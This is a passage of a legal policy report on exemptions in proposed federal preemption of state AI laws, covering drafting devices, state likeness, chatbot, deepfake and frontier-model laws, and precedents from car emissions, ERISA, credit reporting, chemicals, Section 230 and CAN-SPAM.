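# Exemptions in federal AI preemption deals: which state protections are spared, and why

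## What preemption is, how exemptions are written, and the state AI laws at stake

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Legislatures in 38 states adopted AI measures in 2025 alone, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), while Congress has passed little comparable legislation. Technology companies object to following different rules in each state. Since May 2025, the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to override the state rules, and each attempt has included a list of state laws to exempt. This report examines which laws these proposals spare and why.

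In July 2025, the Senate struck the first attempt at federal AI preemption, a ban on enforcing state AI laws, from a tax bill. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted at least 200 state laws that the ban would have blocked. They ranged from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars, as Bloomberg Law reported in *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

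### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides the doctrine in two. Under *express preemption*, Congress writes the displacement of state law into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to enact laws "relating to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Under *implied preemption*, the statute contains no such language, but a court infers the displacement because federal regulation already fills the whole field (as in nuclear safety), because a company cannot obey both laws at once, or because the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to do.

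The AI bills use express preemption, so their effect on state law depends heavily on their exact wording. The wording has mattered more since 2016, when the Supreme Court stopped presuming in express preemption cases that Congress does not mean to displace state law. Judges now follow the plain wording of the clause, and states can no longer count on winning close cases.

How much an exemption has to cover also depends on how broad the preemption clause is. "Relating to" is about as broad as these clauses get. In 1992 the Court held that the airline law, which uses that phrase, displaced state consumer-protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements, which most people would take for ordinary fraud law. A bill that preempted every state law "relating to" AI would need a long list of exemptions just to keep ordinary state laws in force.

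Federal law can also displace only weaker or only stricter state laws. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states demand more. Under the Clean Water Act, as ChangeLab Solutions explains, states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. A federal *ceiling* stops states from going further than federal law. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) gives the example of the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which bars states from adding their own health warnings to cigarette packets.

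A *savings clause* is the part of a statute that lists what the statute does not preempt. The Fair Housing Act has one that leaves state fair-housing laws in place. A *sunset* is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of the House released in June 2026, would end its ban on certain state AI laws after three years.

A savings clause may not protect a state law from preemption. In a 2000 case about car safety, the Supreme Court agreed that such a clause kept the statute's express preemption provision from blocking injured people's lawsuits, but held that implied preemption blocked them anyway. So a state AI law named in a list of exemptions could still be preempted if a court found that it obstructed the rest of the federal act.

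The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as Congress overriding state laws with "national-level standards", which assumes that a federal standard replaces the state law. A *moratorium*, by contrast, stops states from enforcing their laws for a fixed number of years. The Center for American Progress (2025) points out that it neither repeals those laws permanently nor requires a federal rule in their place. Exemptions matter more under a moratorium, because outside them there may be no AI-specific rule at all.

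### How drafters write an exemption

Drafters have six main devices, and they usually combine several.

The simplest way to write an exemption is to name a subject. In December 2025, President Trump ordered advisers to prepare legislation that would preempt state AI laws except those on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchasing, with room to add other topics, according to the DC Journal's summary of the order. An exemption written this way also protects laws that states have not yet passed. But a law can fall under both an exempt subject and a preempted one. A state law requiring a company to train its chatbot not to flirt with a twelve-year-old is a child-safety law, and it also regulates how a model is built, which another clause in the same bill may preempt.

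Drafters can instead exempt a statute by name. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 House bill that never became law, would have done this for Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Naming a law makes it nearly certain that the law is spared, but it does nothing for other states, so their senators have a reason to ask for the same exemption.

A third kind of exemption spares older laws by setting a cut-off date, as Congress did for some state chemical restrictions when it rewrote the federal chemicals law in 2016. This suits fields where states have legislated for decades. State AI laws are so new that most of them could survive or fall depending on whether the exemption covers laws "enacted" or laws "in effect" by the cut-off date. Of the twelve states with laws on companion chatbots in September 2026, nine had laws that would take effect in 2027, so a clause sparing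 laws *in effect* at the end of 2026 would save three of the twelve.

A fourth kind of exemption spares criminal laws, but many statutes are both criminal and civil. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses, makes a violation both a ground for a lawsuit and a Class A misdemeanor (Holland & Knight, 2024). An exemption that covered only criminal penalties could leave a singer unable to sue over a cloned voice, even though a prosecutor could still bring charges.

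The fifth device, the burden test, narrows the exemptions the others create. A state law on an exempt subject survives only if it does not burden AI too heavily. In the summer of 2025, this condition put even the ELVIS Act in doubt. A court would have to judge the burden, so nobody can say in advance which laws would survive.

The sixth, sparing "generally applicable" laws, appears in nearly every proposal.

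### The dispute over "generally applicable"

A state's fraud statute applies to a fraudster who uses a chatbot just as it applies to one who uses a telephone, so in principle a preemption bill aimed at AI rules should leave it in place. Supporters of preemption cite this exemption when critics warn that a bill would put AI companies above the law.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the phrase settles much less than that. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) finds very little agreement among experts on its meaning and no case law that sheds much light on it. All that is certain is that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to make safety disclosures, would probably fail that test because it applies only to AI companies.

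It is harder to say whether the ELVIS Act is a general law. Tennessee passed it in 2024 because AI had become good at copying singers' voices, but its ban on using a voice without permission covers copying by any technology. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) noted that the ban could apply to uses of a voice that have nothing to do with AI. A judge who looks only at the wording would probably call the ban general, but one who considers why the legislature acted might not. Another clause creates liability for distributing an "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorization. Davis Wright Tremaine read that clause as aimed squarely at the makers of AI models and platforms. The ban could therefore survive preemption while the clause on tools does not.

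Bullock adds a third kind of case, a law that was not written with AI in mind but burdens AI more than other technologies. If the test is based on a law's effects, even an old privacy or product-safety statute could lose its protection. Bullock expects long litigation, with courts reaching different answers.

Small differences in wording could then produce odd results. Many states have amended their laws on child sexual abuse material to cover AI-made images. California's version names "artificial-intelligence-generated data", while Alabama's covers images made by "digital, computer generated, or other means" and never mentions AI. The two states punish much the same conduct, yet on a strict reading Alabama's law looks general and California's looks AI-specific. Congress is unlikely to want that outcome, which is one practical reason to name child safety separately instead of relying on the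 general phrase.

Congress could use clearer language. The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on junk email, displaces state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reads this as a test of whether the state law's text names and regulates the preempted subject. The AI proposals have mostly kept "generally applicable", perhaps because each side can read it as it likes.

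### Four kinds of state law

Four groups of state law come up again and again in the negotiations, and they have fared very differently.

**Likeness.** A likeness right is a person's legal control over the use of their name, image or voice, including AI copies. The best-known example is Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which was enacted on 21 March 2024 and took effect on 1 July, according to AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. Tennessee already protected names, photographs and likenesses, and the act added the voice, real or simulated. It applies to anyone who publishes a person's voice or likeness knowing that the use is unauthorized, as well as to the toolmakers already described. It allows for fair use, and the right continues after the person's death. Hawaii followed in July 2026 with a law against using deepfakes of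 people in advertisements without their consent.

**Child safety.** This label covers two quite different sets of laws. The older set is criminal and deals with AI-made sexual images of children. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that at least 30 states had amended their statutes by July 2026 to cover such material expressly. Davis (2026), in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*, put the number of states that ban creating it at 28 that January. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 46 states the same month, but that count covers laws on sexually explicit deepfakes generally, including those of adults. Under most of the child-abuse statutes, whether an image is illegal depends on how closely it resembles a real minor. Texas also makes it a separate felony to use a child's image to train an AI system to produce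 such material, so part of its law regulates how AI is built as well as what it produces.

The newer set governs companion chatbots, systems that simulate an ongoing human relationship with the user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with such laws as of 1 September 2026 in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

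California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has typical requirements. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to a machine, keep a protocol for users in a mental health crisis, block sexual content for minors and prompt minors to take breaks, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law also lets injured people sue, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* identifies as the feature that could be expensive.

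The states' companion chatbot laws are broadly similar but differ in details such as how often a chatbot must remind users that they are talking to AI. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado and Georgia, among others, require a reminder every three hours, California and Idaho require the same reminder only for minors, and Connecticut and Washington require it hourly for minors. Most of the laws exempt customer-service bots and business software. ABC News reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that New York, already one of the twelve states, enacted broader limits in late October on how chatbots may behave with children.

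**Election deepfakes** are AI-made or altered media that falsely show a candidate saying or doing something. Thirty-one states have passed laws on them. Twenty-nine of those laws were in effect in August 2026, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures' count in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts have blocked the other two, California's and Hawaii's, on free-speech grounds.

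Most of the laws require a label on the advertisement rather than banning it, and most of those with a time limit apply only in the 90 days before an election. Colorado requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* lists four states that prohibit deceptive deepfakes even if they are labeled: Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas. Axios leaves Oregon off its list. Texas's ban applies only in the 30 days before an election, while Maryland's applies all year. The laws usually exempt news organizations and obvious satire.

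**Frontier models.** Only three states have laws imposing safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in late 2025. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, was still awaiting the governor's decision when the Great American AI Act appeared. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

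All three laws follow one template and concern *catastrophic risk*, the danger that a single incident involving a model causes mass death or injury or very large property damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes their common duties. The largest developers (in Illinois, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit these risks, how they protect the model's weights from theft, and who in the company decides on a release. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations.

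Illinois goes beyond the other two by requiring an annual independent audit of the developer's compliance. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin in a second stage. The act also reserves AI regulation to the state and preempts local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The six devices give these three laws the least protection of the four groups. The laws single out AI, so an exemption for "generally applicable" laws will not cover them. They work through civil penalties, so an exemption for criminal law will not cover them either, and the oldest dates only from the autumn of 2025. The usual exemptions do not cover them unless Congress names their subject or the statutes themselves.

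## Cars, health plans, credit reports and chemicals: exemptions won from 1967 to 2016

Long before AI, Congress sometimes spared particular state laws when it overrode state rules in other industries. In four well-documented cases, carmakers, employers, lenders and chemical companies each wanted a single national rule, and each time a few states won an exemption. The exemptions varied widely in how much they protected and how well they lasted.

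### Cars: a waiver written for one state

California adopted the country's first standards for car exhaust in the 1960s, because cars caused an unusually large share of the smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers tolerated this at first, but the industry "panicked" when New York began to discuss its own standards, the political scientist David Vogel told Fox in *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (2018). Federal officials disliked the prospect too. In 1965 James Quigley, a federal health official, told senators that designing engines separately for Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania would drive a manufacturer out of his mind, according to testimony reprinted in the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). In 1967 his department asked Congress to preempt state standards.

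The Air Quality Act of 1967 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 90-148*) barred states from adopting or enforcing "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles". The next subsection required the secretary of health, education and welfare to waive the ban for any state that had adopted emission standards, "other than crankcase emission standards", before 30 March 1966. Only California met that condition, though the act does not name it. The secretary could refuse a waiver only on finding that the state did not need stricter standards "to meet compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that its standards conflicted with the federal provisions on feasibility. This put the burden of proof on the federal government rather than on California.

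The waiver nearly failed in the House. The Senate had passed the bill with the waiver, which Senator George Murphy, a California Republican, had proposed. According to Vogel, Robert Kennedy had advised the Californians to win over Southern Democrats by arguing for states' rights. In the House, the carmakers relied on John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat with Ford in his district. Dingell offered an amendment to apply the federal rules to California too, and a committee removed the waiver, according to & the West's *California’s Vehicle Emissions Fight Continues a 50-Year Struggle*. California's members of both parties, backed by Governor Ronald Reagan, persuaded the full House to restore it by a wide margin. The House then passed the bill 362 to 0, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > House > Vote 190*.

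Carmakers lost that fight but got most of what they had asked for. The Senate committee reasoned that an industry facing "only one potential variation" could still keep its costs down. John Moss, a California congressman, called his state "a unique laboratory" whose pollution controls the rest of the country could later use.

In 1977 Congress loosened the terms of California's exemption. Until then, every California standard had to be at least as strict as its federal counterpart. California cared most about nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, but engines that emitted less of them had trouble meeting the federal limit on carbon monoxide. The amendments let California judge its standards "in the aggregate", so a strict limit on one pollutant could make up for a lenient limit on another.

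The same amendments opened the exemption to other states, many of which were missing federal clean-air deadlines and wanted to require cleaner cars. Section 177 of the Clean Air Act let them adopt California's standards if they copied those standards exactly and gave carmakers two years' notice. In *Ford Motor Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that a car meeting California's standards but not the federal ones could not be sold in a state that had kept the federal standards. In 1990 Congress barred states from forcing manufacturers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the federal car and the California car.

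Congress accepted California's exception in 1967 because it covered a single state. By 2024, seventeen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2024). Together with California, they accounted for about 40 percent of the new cars and light trucks registered in 2023.

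The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which took over the waivers in 1970, granted nearly everything California asked for in more than 100 requests. Its one refusal, in 2008, concerned greenhouse gases. The agency concluded that because these gases mix evenly through the atmosphere, California had no local conditions that justified its own limits. The EPA reversed that decision the next year, withdrew a later greenhouse gas waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. The 2008 reasoning could be used against a state that sought an AI exemption on the same terms, because a catastrophe caused by an AI model would not be a local condition either.

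In 2019 the first Trump administration also attacked California's standards through a separate statute. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 bars state laws "related to fuel economy standards", and a car's carbon dioxide emissions depend closely on how much fuel it burns. Dotson (2020), in *State Authority To Regulate Mobile Source Greenhouse Gas Emissions, Part 2*, collected the evidence against reading the act to preempt California's standards. Nobody at the 1975 hearings asked Congress to curtail them. In 2007 Congress debated whether to preempt the state's greenhouse gas rules, decided against it, and used them as a baseline for federal vehicle purchases. This is strong evidence of what Congress intended, but it would count for less with a judge who starts from the words "related to". The episode shows that an exemption in one statute may need protection from the preemption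 clause in another.

The worst defeat for California's exemption came in 2025, when Congress voted to revoke three of the state's waivers. The House passed the three resolutions on 30 April and 1 May with some Democratic votes, as reported in Inside Climate News' *Ignoring Federal Law, House GOP Targets California’s Nation-Leading Vehicle Pollution Rules*. One targeted the state's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The resolutions relied on the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent agency rule and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. The Government Accountability Office had concluded that a waiver is not a rule under that act, but the Senate passed the resolutions on 22 May, the day the House passed its first moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump signed the resolutions in June, and California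 and ten other states sued.

### Health plans: a clause that grew in conference

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) regulates the pensions and other benefits that private employers provide. Its preemption clause is among the broadest that Congress has enacted. The 1958 statute that ERISA replaced preempted very little state law, according to Health Plan Law's summary of work by the historian James Wooten. The House and Senate versions of ERISA preempted more, but within limits. Conison's *ERISA and the Language of Preemption* quotes one draft that would have displaced state laws on the "fiduciary, reporting, and disclosure responsibilities" of people who run benefit plans, and another that would have displaced state laws on "the subject matters regulated by this Act". The conference committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills dropped these limits, and the enacted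 clause displaces all state laws that "may now or hereafter relate to any employee benefit plan".

Employers and unions wanted the preemption clause because they feared that each state would regulate their health plans differently. John Erlenborn, a House Republican who helped to write ERISA, later called the clause "the keystone to the enactment of ERISA", according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans. Senator Jacob Javits, the act's principal author, asked the Labor Department's solicitor, William Kilberg, about the new language, and Kilberg remembers replying, "I'm not sure what it means." The conferees filed their report on 12 August 1974 and both chambers had approved it by 22 August, which left Congress little time to study the language.

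The Supreme Court read ERISA's preemption clause broadly. In *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (1983), it held that a New York civil rights law protecting pregnant workers' benefits related to benefit plans, and so fell under the clause, even though it was a general law against discrimination. New York could enforce the law against those plans only where it forbade something that federal law also forbade.

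ERISA's broad preemption clause would, on its own, have overridden much of state insurance law, which Congress had deliberately left to the states since 1945. ERISA therefore has a savings clause for any state law that "regulates insurance, banking, or securities". It also exempts any "generally applicable criminal law", wording similar to that in the AI bills. The next paragraph of the statute, known as the *deemer clause*, narrows the insurance exemption. It bars states from treating ("deeming") an employer's benefit plan as an insurance company in order to regulate it.

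If a state requires every health insurance policy to cover mental illness, it can enforce that rule against an insurer that sells a policy to an employer. If the employer instead pays its workers' medical bills out of its own funds, there may be no insurance policy to regulate, and the state cannot treat the plan itself as insurance. The Supreme Court confirmed the first rule in *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985) and the second in *FMC v. Holliday* (1990). An employer can therefore avoid state insurance law by changing how it pays claims. Well over half of workers with employer health coverage are now in self-funded plans. For many years ERISA had almost no rules about what a health plan must cover, so workers in those plans lost the state's protection and got little federal protection instead.

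Hawaii's exemption came separately. In June 1974, three months before ERISA became law, the state began requiring most employers to provide health insurance. Standard Oil of California sued, and the courts held that ERISA preempted the requirement. In January 1983, Congress exempted the state's law, the Hawaii Prepaid Health Care Act, by name.

Congress exempted the Hawaiian law only as it stood on 2 September 1974, the day ERISA became law, and allowed later amendments only to the extent that they helped the state administer the law effectively. It also said that the exemption should not be a precedent for other states, and no other state has obtained one. Hawaii's law still limits a worker's share of the premium to 1.5 percent of wages because the state cannot change the figure without risking preemption.

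### Credit reports: a temporary preemption that became permanent

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 left states free to protect consumers more strictly than federal law did. In 1996 Congress withdrew that freedom for seven subjects, including how quickly a credit bureau must investigate a disputed entry, what lenders must do when they supply data to a bureau, and how companies under common ownership share customer information.

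Lenders wanted uniform rules, and the states that already had stricter ones got individual exemptions. The 1996 law preempted state rules on sharing information between affiliated companies, except for parts of a Vermont statute. It also preempted state rules on the duties of lenders who supply data, except for one section each of Massachusetts and California law. Each exemption covered the provision "as in effect on September 30, 1996", the day the federal law was enacted.

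The preemption also had an expiry date, 1 January 2004, after which states could again pass stricter laws on the seven subjects. According to Mondaq's *The FACT Act's Effect on Federal Preemption*, the expiry clause exempted only laws enacted after that date, so a state that passed its law earlier would have had to pass it again.

Both the states and the credit industry prepared for the deadline. In 2003 the credit bureau TransUnion brought together lenders of different sizes to argue for an extension before legislative representatives (CU Times, *TransUnion says extension of FCRA federal exemption critical*, 2003). One panelist warned that people with identical credit histories in Pennsylvania and New Jersey could pay different prices for the same loan. Representative Paul Kanjorski told the House that losing national standards would cut gross domestic product by 2 percent (Congressional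 Record, 2003). That figure came from a report commissioned by the Financial Services Roundtable, an industry group, so it is better evidence of the industry's fear than of the likely economic loss. Meanwhile, California enacted new limits on information sharing between affiliates, and other states were working on theirs.

Congress made the preemption permanent in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, signed on 4 December 2003 (Congressional Research Service, *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 2003). The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission then issued a rule that put the new preemption into effect on 31 December, one day before the old one was due to lapse.

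In return, consumers got benefits including free credit reports, a right to see their credit scores and new protections against identity theft. But Consumer Reports (2013) called permanent preemption the "biggest loss" in the act. Many of the stricter state provisions on sharing information never took effect, according to FindLaw's *New Law Extends Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption*. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that federal law overrode California's new limits as far as they covered consumer-report information. Vermont kept its older rule because Congress had exempted it by name in 1996.

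The expiry date led to a second negotiation, not a return of power to the states. By then lenders had spent seven years building their business around uniform rules and could present any change as a disruption. States had no comparable argument, because nobody had lived under the laws that the preemption had blocked. The date did give consumer advocates some leverage, because lenders needed a bill before the end of 2003 and had to accept new duties to get one. This is only one case, but the three-year sunset in the Great American AI Act would set up the same kind of second negotiation.

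### Chemicals: dates, pauses and Proposition 65

For decades after Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, the EPA restricted very few chemicals, and states increasingly imposed their own restrictions. Manufacturers facing different state bans were willing to accept a stronger federal regulator in exchange for preemption of state rules. This led to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, signed in June 2016. California had the most to lose from preemption because its Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to hundreds of chemicals. Senator Barbara Boxer of California, the senior Democrat on the environment committee, opposed the early drafts because of their preemption provisions.

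The final law has two cut-off dates. States may keep enforcing any action they took on a particular chemical before 22 April 2016. They may also keep enforcing, and take new action under, any state law that was in effect on 31 August 2003. K&L Gates' *The Most Contentious Issue* (2016) describes these provisions as a critical part of the compromise. The 2003 date protects Proposition 65 and a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals without naming either, which Environmental Defense Fund's *What is Preempted and Not Preempted* (2016) calls "an indirect way" of preserving them. California can therefore add a newly suspect chemical to its Proposition 65 list, while a state that passed a similar statute in 2010 has no such protection for its new listings.

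The cutoff date for sparing individual state actions moved later as the bill changed. A draft from March 2015 spared actions taken before 1 January of that year, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2015). Another version used August 2015, and the enacted law used April 2016. The later dates covered more state restrictions, so states gained because the negotiations took so long.

Federal law preempts newer state restrictions one chemical at a time, when the EPA takes final action by either restricting a substance or finding that it poses no unreasonable risk. After such a finding, states cannot restrict the chemical even though the federal government doesn't either.

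States also face a pause while the EPA evaluates a chemical it has chosen for review. A senator explained the limits on that pause in the Congressional Record. After the EPA announces its choice, states have up to a year and a half to act before the pause applies. The first ten chemicals under review were exempt from the pause, and so are chemicals that manufacturers ask the agency to evaluate. The pause also ends if the EPA misses its deadline.

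A state can ask for a waiver during the pause or after a final federal rule. For a waiver after a final rule, the state must show, among other things, that "compelling conditions" justify it, similar to the 1967 wording on cars. But the EPA had to grant California's car waiver unless it found a reason to refuse, whereas a state seeking this chemicals waiver has to make the case for it, and the agency may still turn it down.

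The preemption has taken effect slowly. Bloomberg Law's *TSCA Preemption* (2017) described it as "complicated but limited" and predicted that the EPA would review perhaps twenty chemicals at a time out of thousands on the market. The agency did not finish the first restriction based on its new evaluations, on a form of asbestos, until March 2024. Toxic-Free Future, which campaigns for stricter rules, still thinks Congress cut state authority too far, but its guide, *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026), concludes that states can keep taking the lead on many, if not most, chemicals.

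### Who won, and what the dates protected

Nearly all the states that won an exemption of their own already had a law in force when Congress wrote the preemption clause. Their other sources of leverage varied. California had a large delegation that voted together in 1967 and a senator in a strong committee position in 2016. Insurance regulators had an established system in every state, so they won an exemption for a whole subject. Hawaii had only four members of Congress and had already lost in court. It probably succeeded because it asked for an exemption for only one law, frozen, with a promise that no other state would get the same.

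The exemptions favored existing state laws over future ones, but the existing laws did not have to be very old. California won its waiver in 1967 with exhaust standards that dated from 1964. How much power a state kept depended more on what the cut-off date applied to than on the age of its law. In 1967 and with Proposition 65, Congress used a date to identify the state or statute it meant to protect, then let that state keep making new rules. For Hawaii and Vermont, the exemption covered only the law as it stood on the cut-off date.

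The exemptions written directly into statutes have also been more durable. ERISA's insurance clause, Hawaii's exemption, Vermont's credit rule and Proposition 65 all survive. California's right to set car standards depends on federal officials approving each new set, and opponents used that requirement to challenge the standards in 2008, 2019 and 2025.

Whether an exemption protects a state's authority or freezes its existing law would matter a great deal for frontier-model laws, which legislators expect to revise as models change. If Congress spared California's SB 53 "as in effect" on some date in 2026, the state could keep enforcing its disclosure rules but could not later add an annual audit like the one Illinois requires.

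## Online speech, spam and privacy: exemptions from 1996 to 2024

A web page or an email can reach every state at once, and whoever posts or sends it often cannot tell where the reader lives. Online companies have argued since the 1990s that this makes separate state rules unworkable. Congress accepted the argument in 1996 for services that host other people's posts and in 2003 for commercial email. Each time, it left a short list of state laws in force. In 2022 and 2024, members of Congress proposed consumer privacy bills with much longer lists of exemptions, but neither bill reached a floor vote.

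### Section 230 and the laws it spares

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Its main provision bars treating a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person libeled on a forum can sue the author of the post but usually not the forum. Section 230 also bars claims under any state or local law that is "inconsistent with this section". Congress did not replace the displaced state rules with federal duties for websites, so Section 230 works much like a moratorium with no end date.

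According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, the statute's immunity does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property law, or certain laws on electronic communications privacy and sex trafficking. An exception for state laws "consistent" with Section 230 gives states very little, because websites seek immunity from the inconsistent ones.

Courts disagree about the exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property" because Congress did not define the term. Copyright and patent law clearly qualify. A likeness right is harder to classify, since it exists mostly in state law and derives from both privacy and property law.

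The narrow reading comes from *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC* (2007), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Perfect 10 published an adult magazine, and many of its models had signed their publicity rights over to it. When its pictures appeared on other websites, it sued a company that hosted those sites and another that processed their payments. The court held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. The judges reasoned that state laws differ in their names, purposes and remedies, and that a service available everywhere would have to defend itself under all of them. They wrote that including state law would "fatally undermine" the immunity.

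Fourteen years later, the Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, sued under Pennsylvania's likeness statute after a photograph taken without her knowledge was used to advertise a dating service on Facebook. The majority held that "any law" includes state law, noting that Congress had said so elsewhere in the same list when it wanted a narrower meaning. To decide whether a likeness right is intellectual property, the judges compared dictionaries and gave the most weight to legal ones, including *Black's Law Dictionary*, which lists publicity rights. Facebook argued that a patchwork of state rights would defeat the purpose of Section 230. The court answered that property rights help markets work, which was also one of Congress's aims.

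Judge Cowen dissented, warning of an influx of "disparate and downright confusing" state claims. The majority tried to limit that risk by noting that Pennsylvania protects only a likeness whose commercial value comes from an investment of "time, effort, and money", and by giving no opinion on other states' laws.

*A Right of Publicity for the Digital Commercial Landscape* (Wilson, 2025) contrasts Hepp's success with a similar plaintiff's defeat soon afterward in a New York federal court. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the judge looked at how New York courts had described the state's statute and concluded that it protects privacy, not intellectual property. So a person whose face appears in a fake advertisement may be able to sue the platform in federal court in Pennsylvania but not in California or New York.

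Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, sued Facebook under the state's likeness statute after scammers used his name and image to sell cannabis-derived products. Facebook argued that, under the statute's own terms, it is not an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. The judge refused to let the wording of a state act determine a federal immunity, in a passage the law professor Eric Goldman quotes in *Rounding Up Three Recent Section 230 Decisions*.

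In *Huckabee v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit revived the claim without discussing the exception. The appeal depended on what Meta, Facebook's owner, knew, because Arkansas holds a platform liable only if it knew of the violation or knew facts that made it apparent. A platform without Section 230's protection therefore still has whatever defenses the state law provides. In *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*, Goldman argues that this is too little, because inquiries into a publisher's knowledge are unpredictable and sparing publishers from them is one of Section 230's main strengths.

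Congress could end the uncertainty by classifying likeness rights as intellectual property or by repealing Section 230. The federal digital-replica bill would classify the right it creates that way, and Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft would repeal Section 230.

### The exception Congress added in 2018

The original list of exemptions left out state criminal law. In 2013 most state attorneys general asked Congress to add it, largely because of Backpage, a classified-advertising site that carried ads for prostitution, some of them for trafficked children. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 barred a lawsuit against Backpage by young women who had been trafficked as minors.

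Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which passed the House 388 to 25 and the Senate 97 to 2 and became law in April 2018. It lets victims bring federal civil claims against websites. It also lets states prosecute websites, but only for conduct that would violate federal laws on sex trafficking or promoting prostitution. If a state defined the offense more broadly, Section 230 would still protect websites from prosecution for the additional conduct.

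The attorneys general had asked for an exemption covering all state criminal law. The amendment exempted only trafficking, on federal terms, and followed a scandal that hardly anyone in Congress would defend. It also affected how judges read the older exceptions. In *Hepp*, the court noted that Congress had mentioned state law twice more when it added the trafficking exception. The majority took this as more evidence that Congress used plain words when it wanted to limit an exception.

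### CAN-SPAM and the words "falsity or deception"

By 2003 spam made up more than half of all email, according to Ford's *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act* (2005). Thirty-eight states had passed laws about it. California's newest law, due to take effect on 1 January 2004, was among the strictest. It barred businesses from sending advertising email to people who had not agreed to receive it, and it let recipients sue for $1,000 a message.

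President George W. Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003, and its preemption section took effect on 1 January 2004, according to the U.S. Code's *Effect on other laws*. California's consent rule therefore never took effect. The federal law lets a business email anyone until that person asks it to stop, and it gives ordinary recipients no right to sue.

The act displaces any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except to the extent that the law "prohibits falsity or deception" in a message. It also spares state laws that are not specific to email, such as trespass and contract law, and laws on fraud and computer crime. According to the Senate committee's report on the bill, a state could still punish deceptive headers and subject lines but could no longer require particular labels or formats.

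If Congress spared only state laws against "deception" in a future AI bill, a court following the committee's reasoning could strike down the labeling rules in most state election-deepfake laws and keep only the outright bans.

The first appeals court to interpret the exception heard a dispute involving Mark Mumma, who ran an Oklahoma web company and a site called sueaspammer.com. After receiving cruise offers by email, he refused to use the unsubscribe link, because "only idiots do that", and threatened to sue for at least $150,000 unless the sender paid him $6,250. The sender's parent company, Omega World Travel, sued first, over web posts that called it a spammer, and Mumma's company brought its spam claims as counterclaims. The messages contained errors, such as a return address that the cruise company had apparently stopped using, and Oklahoma's statute seemed to punish even such minor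 errors.

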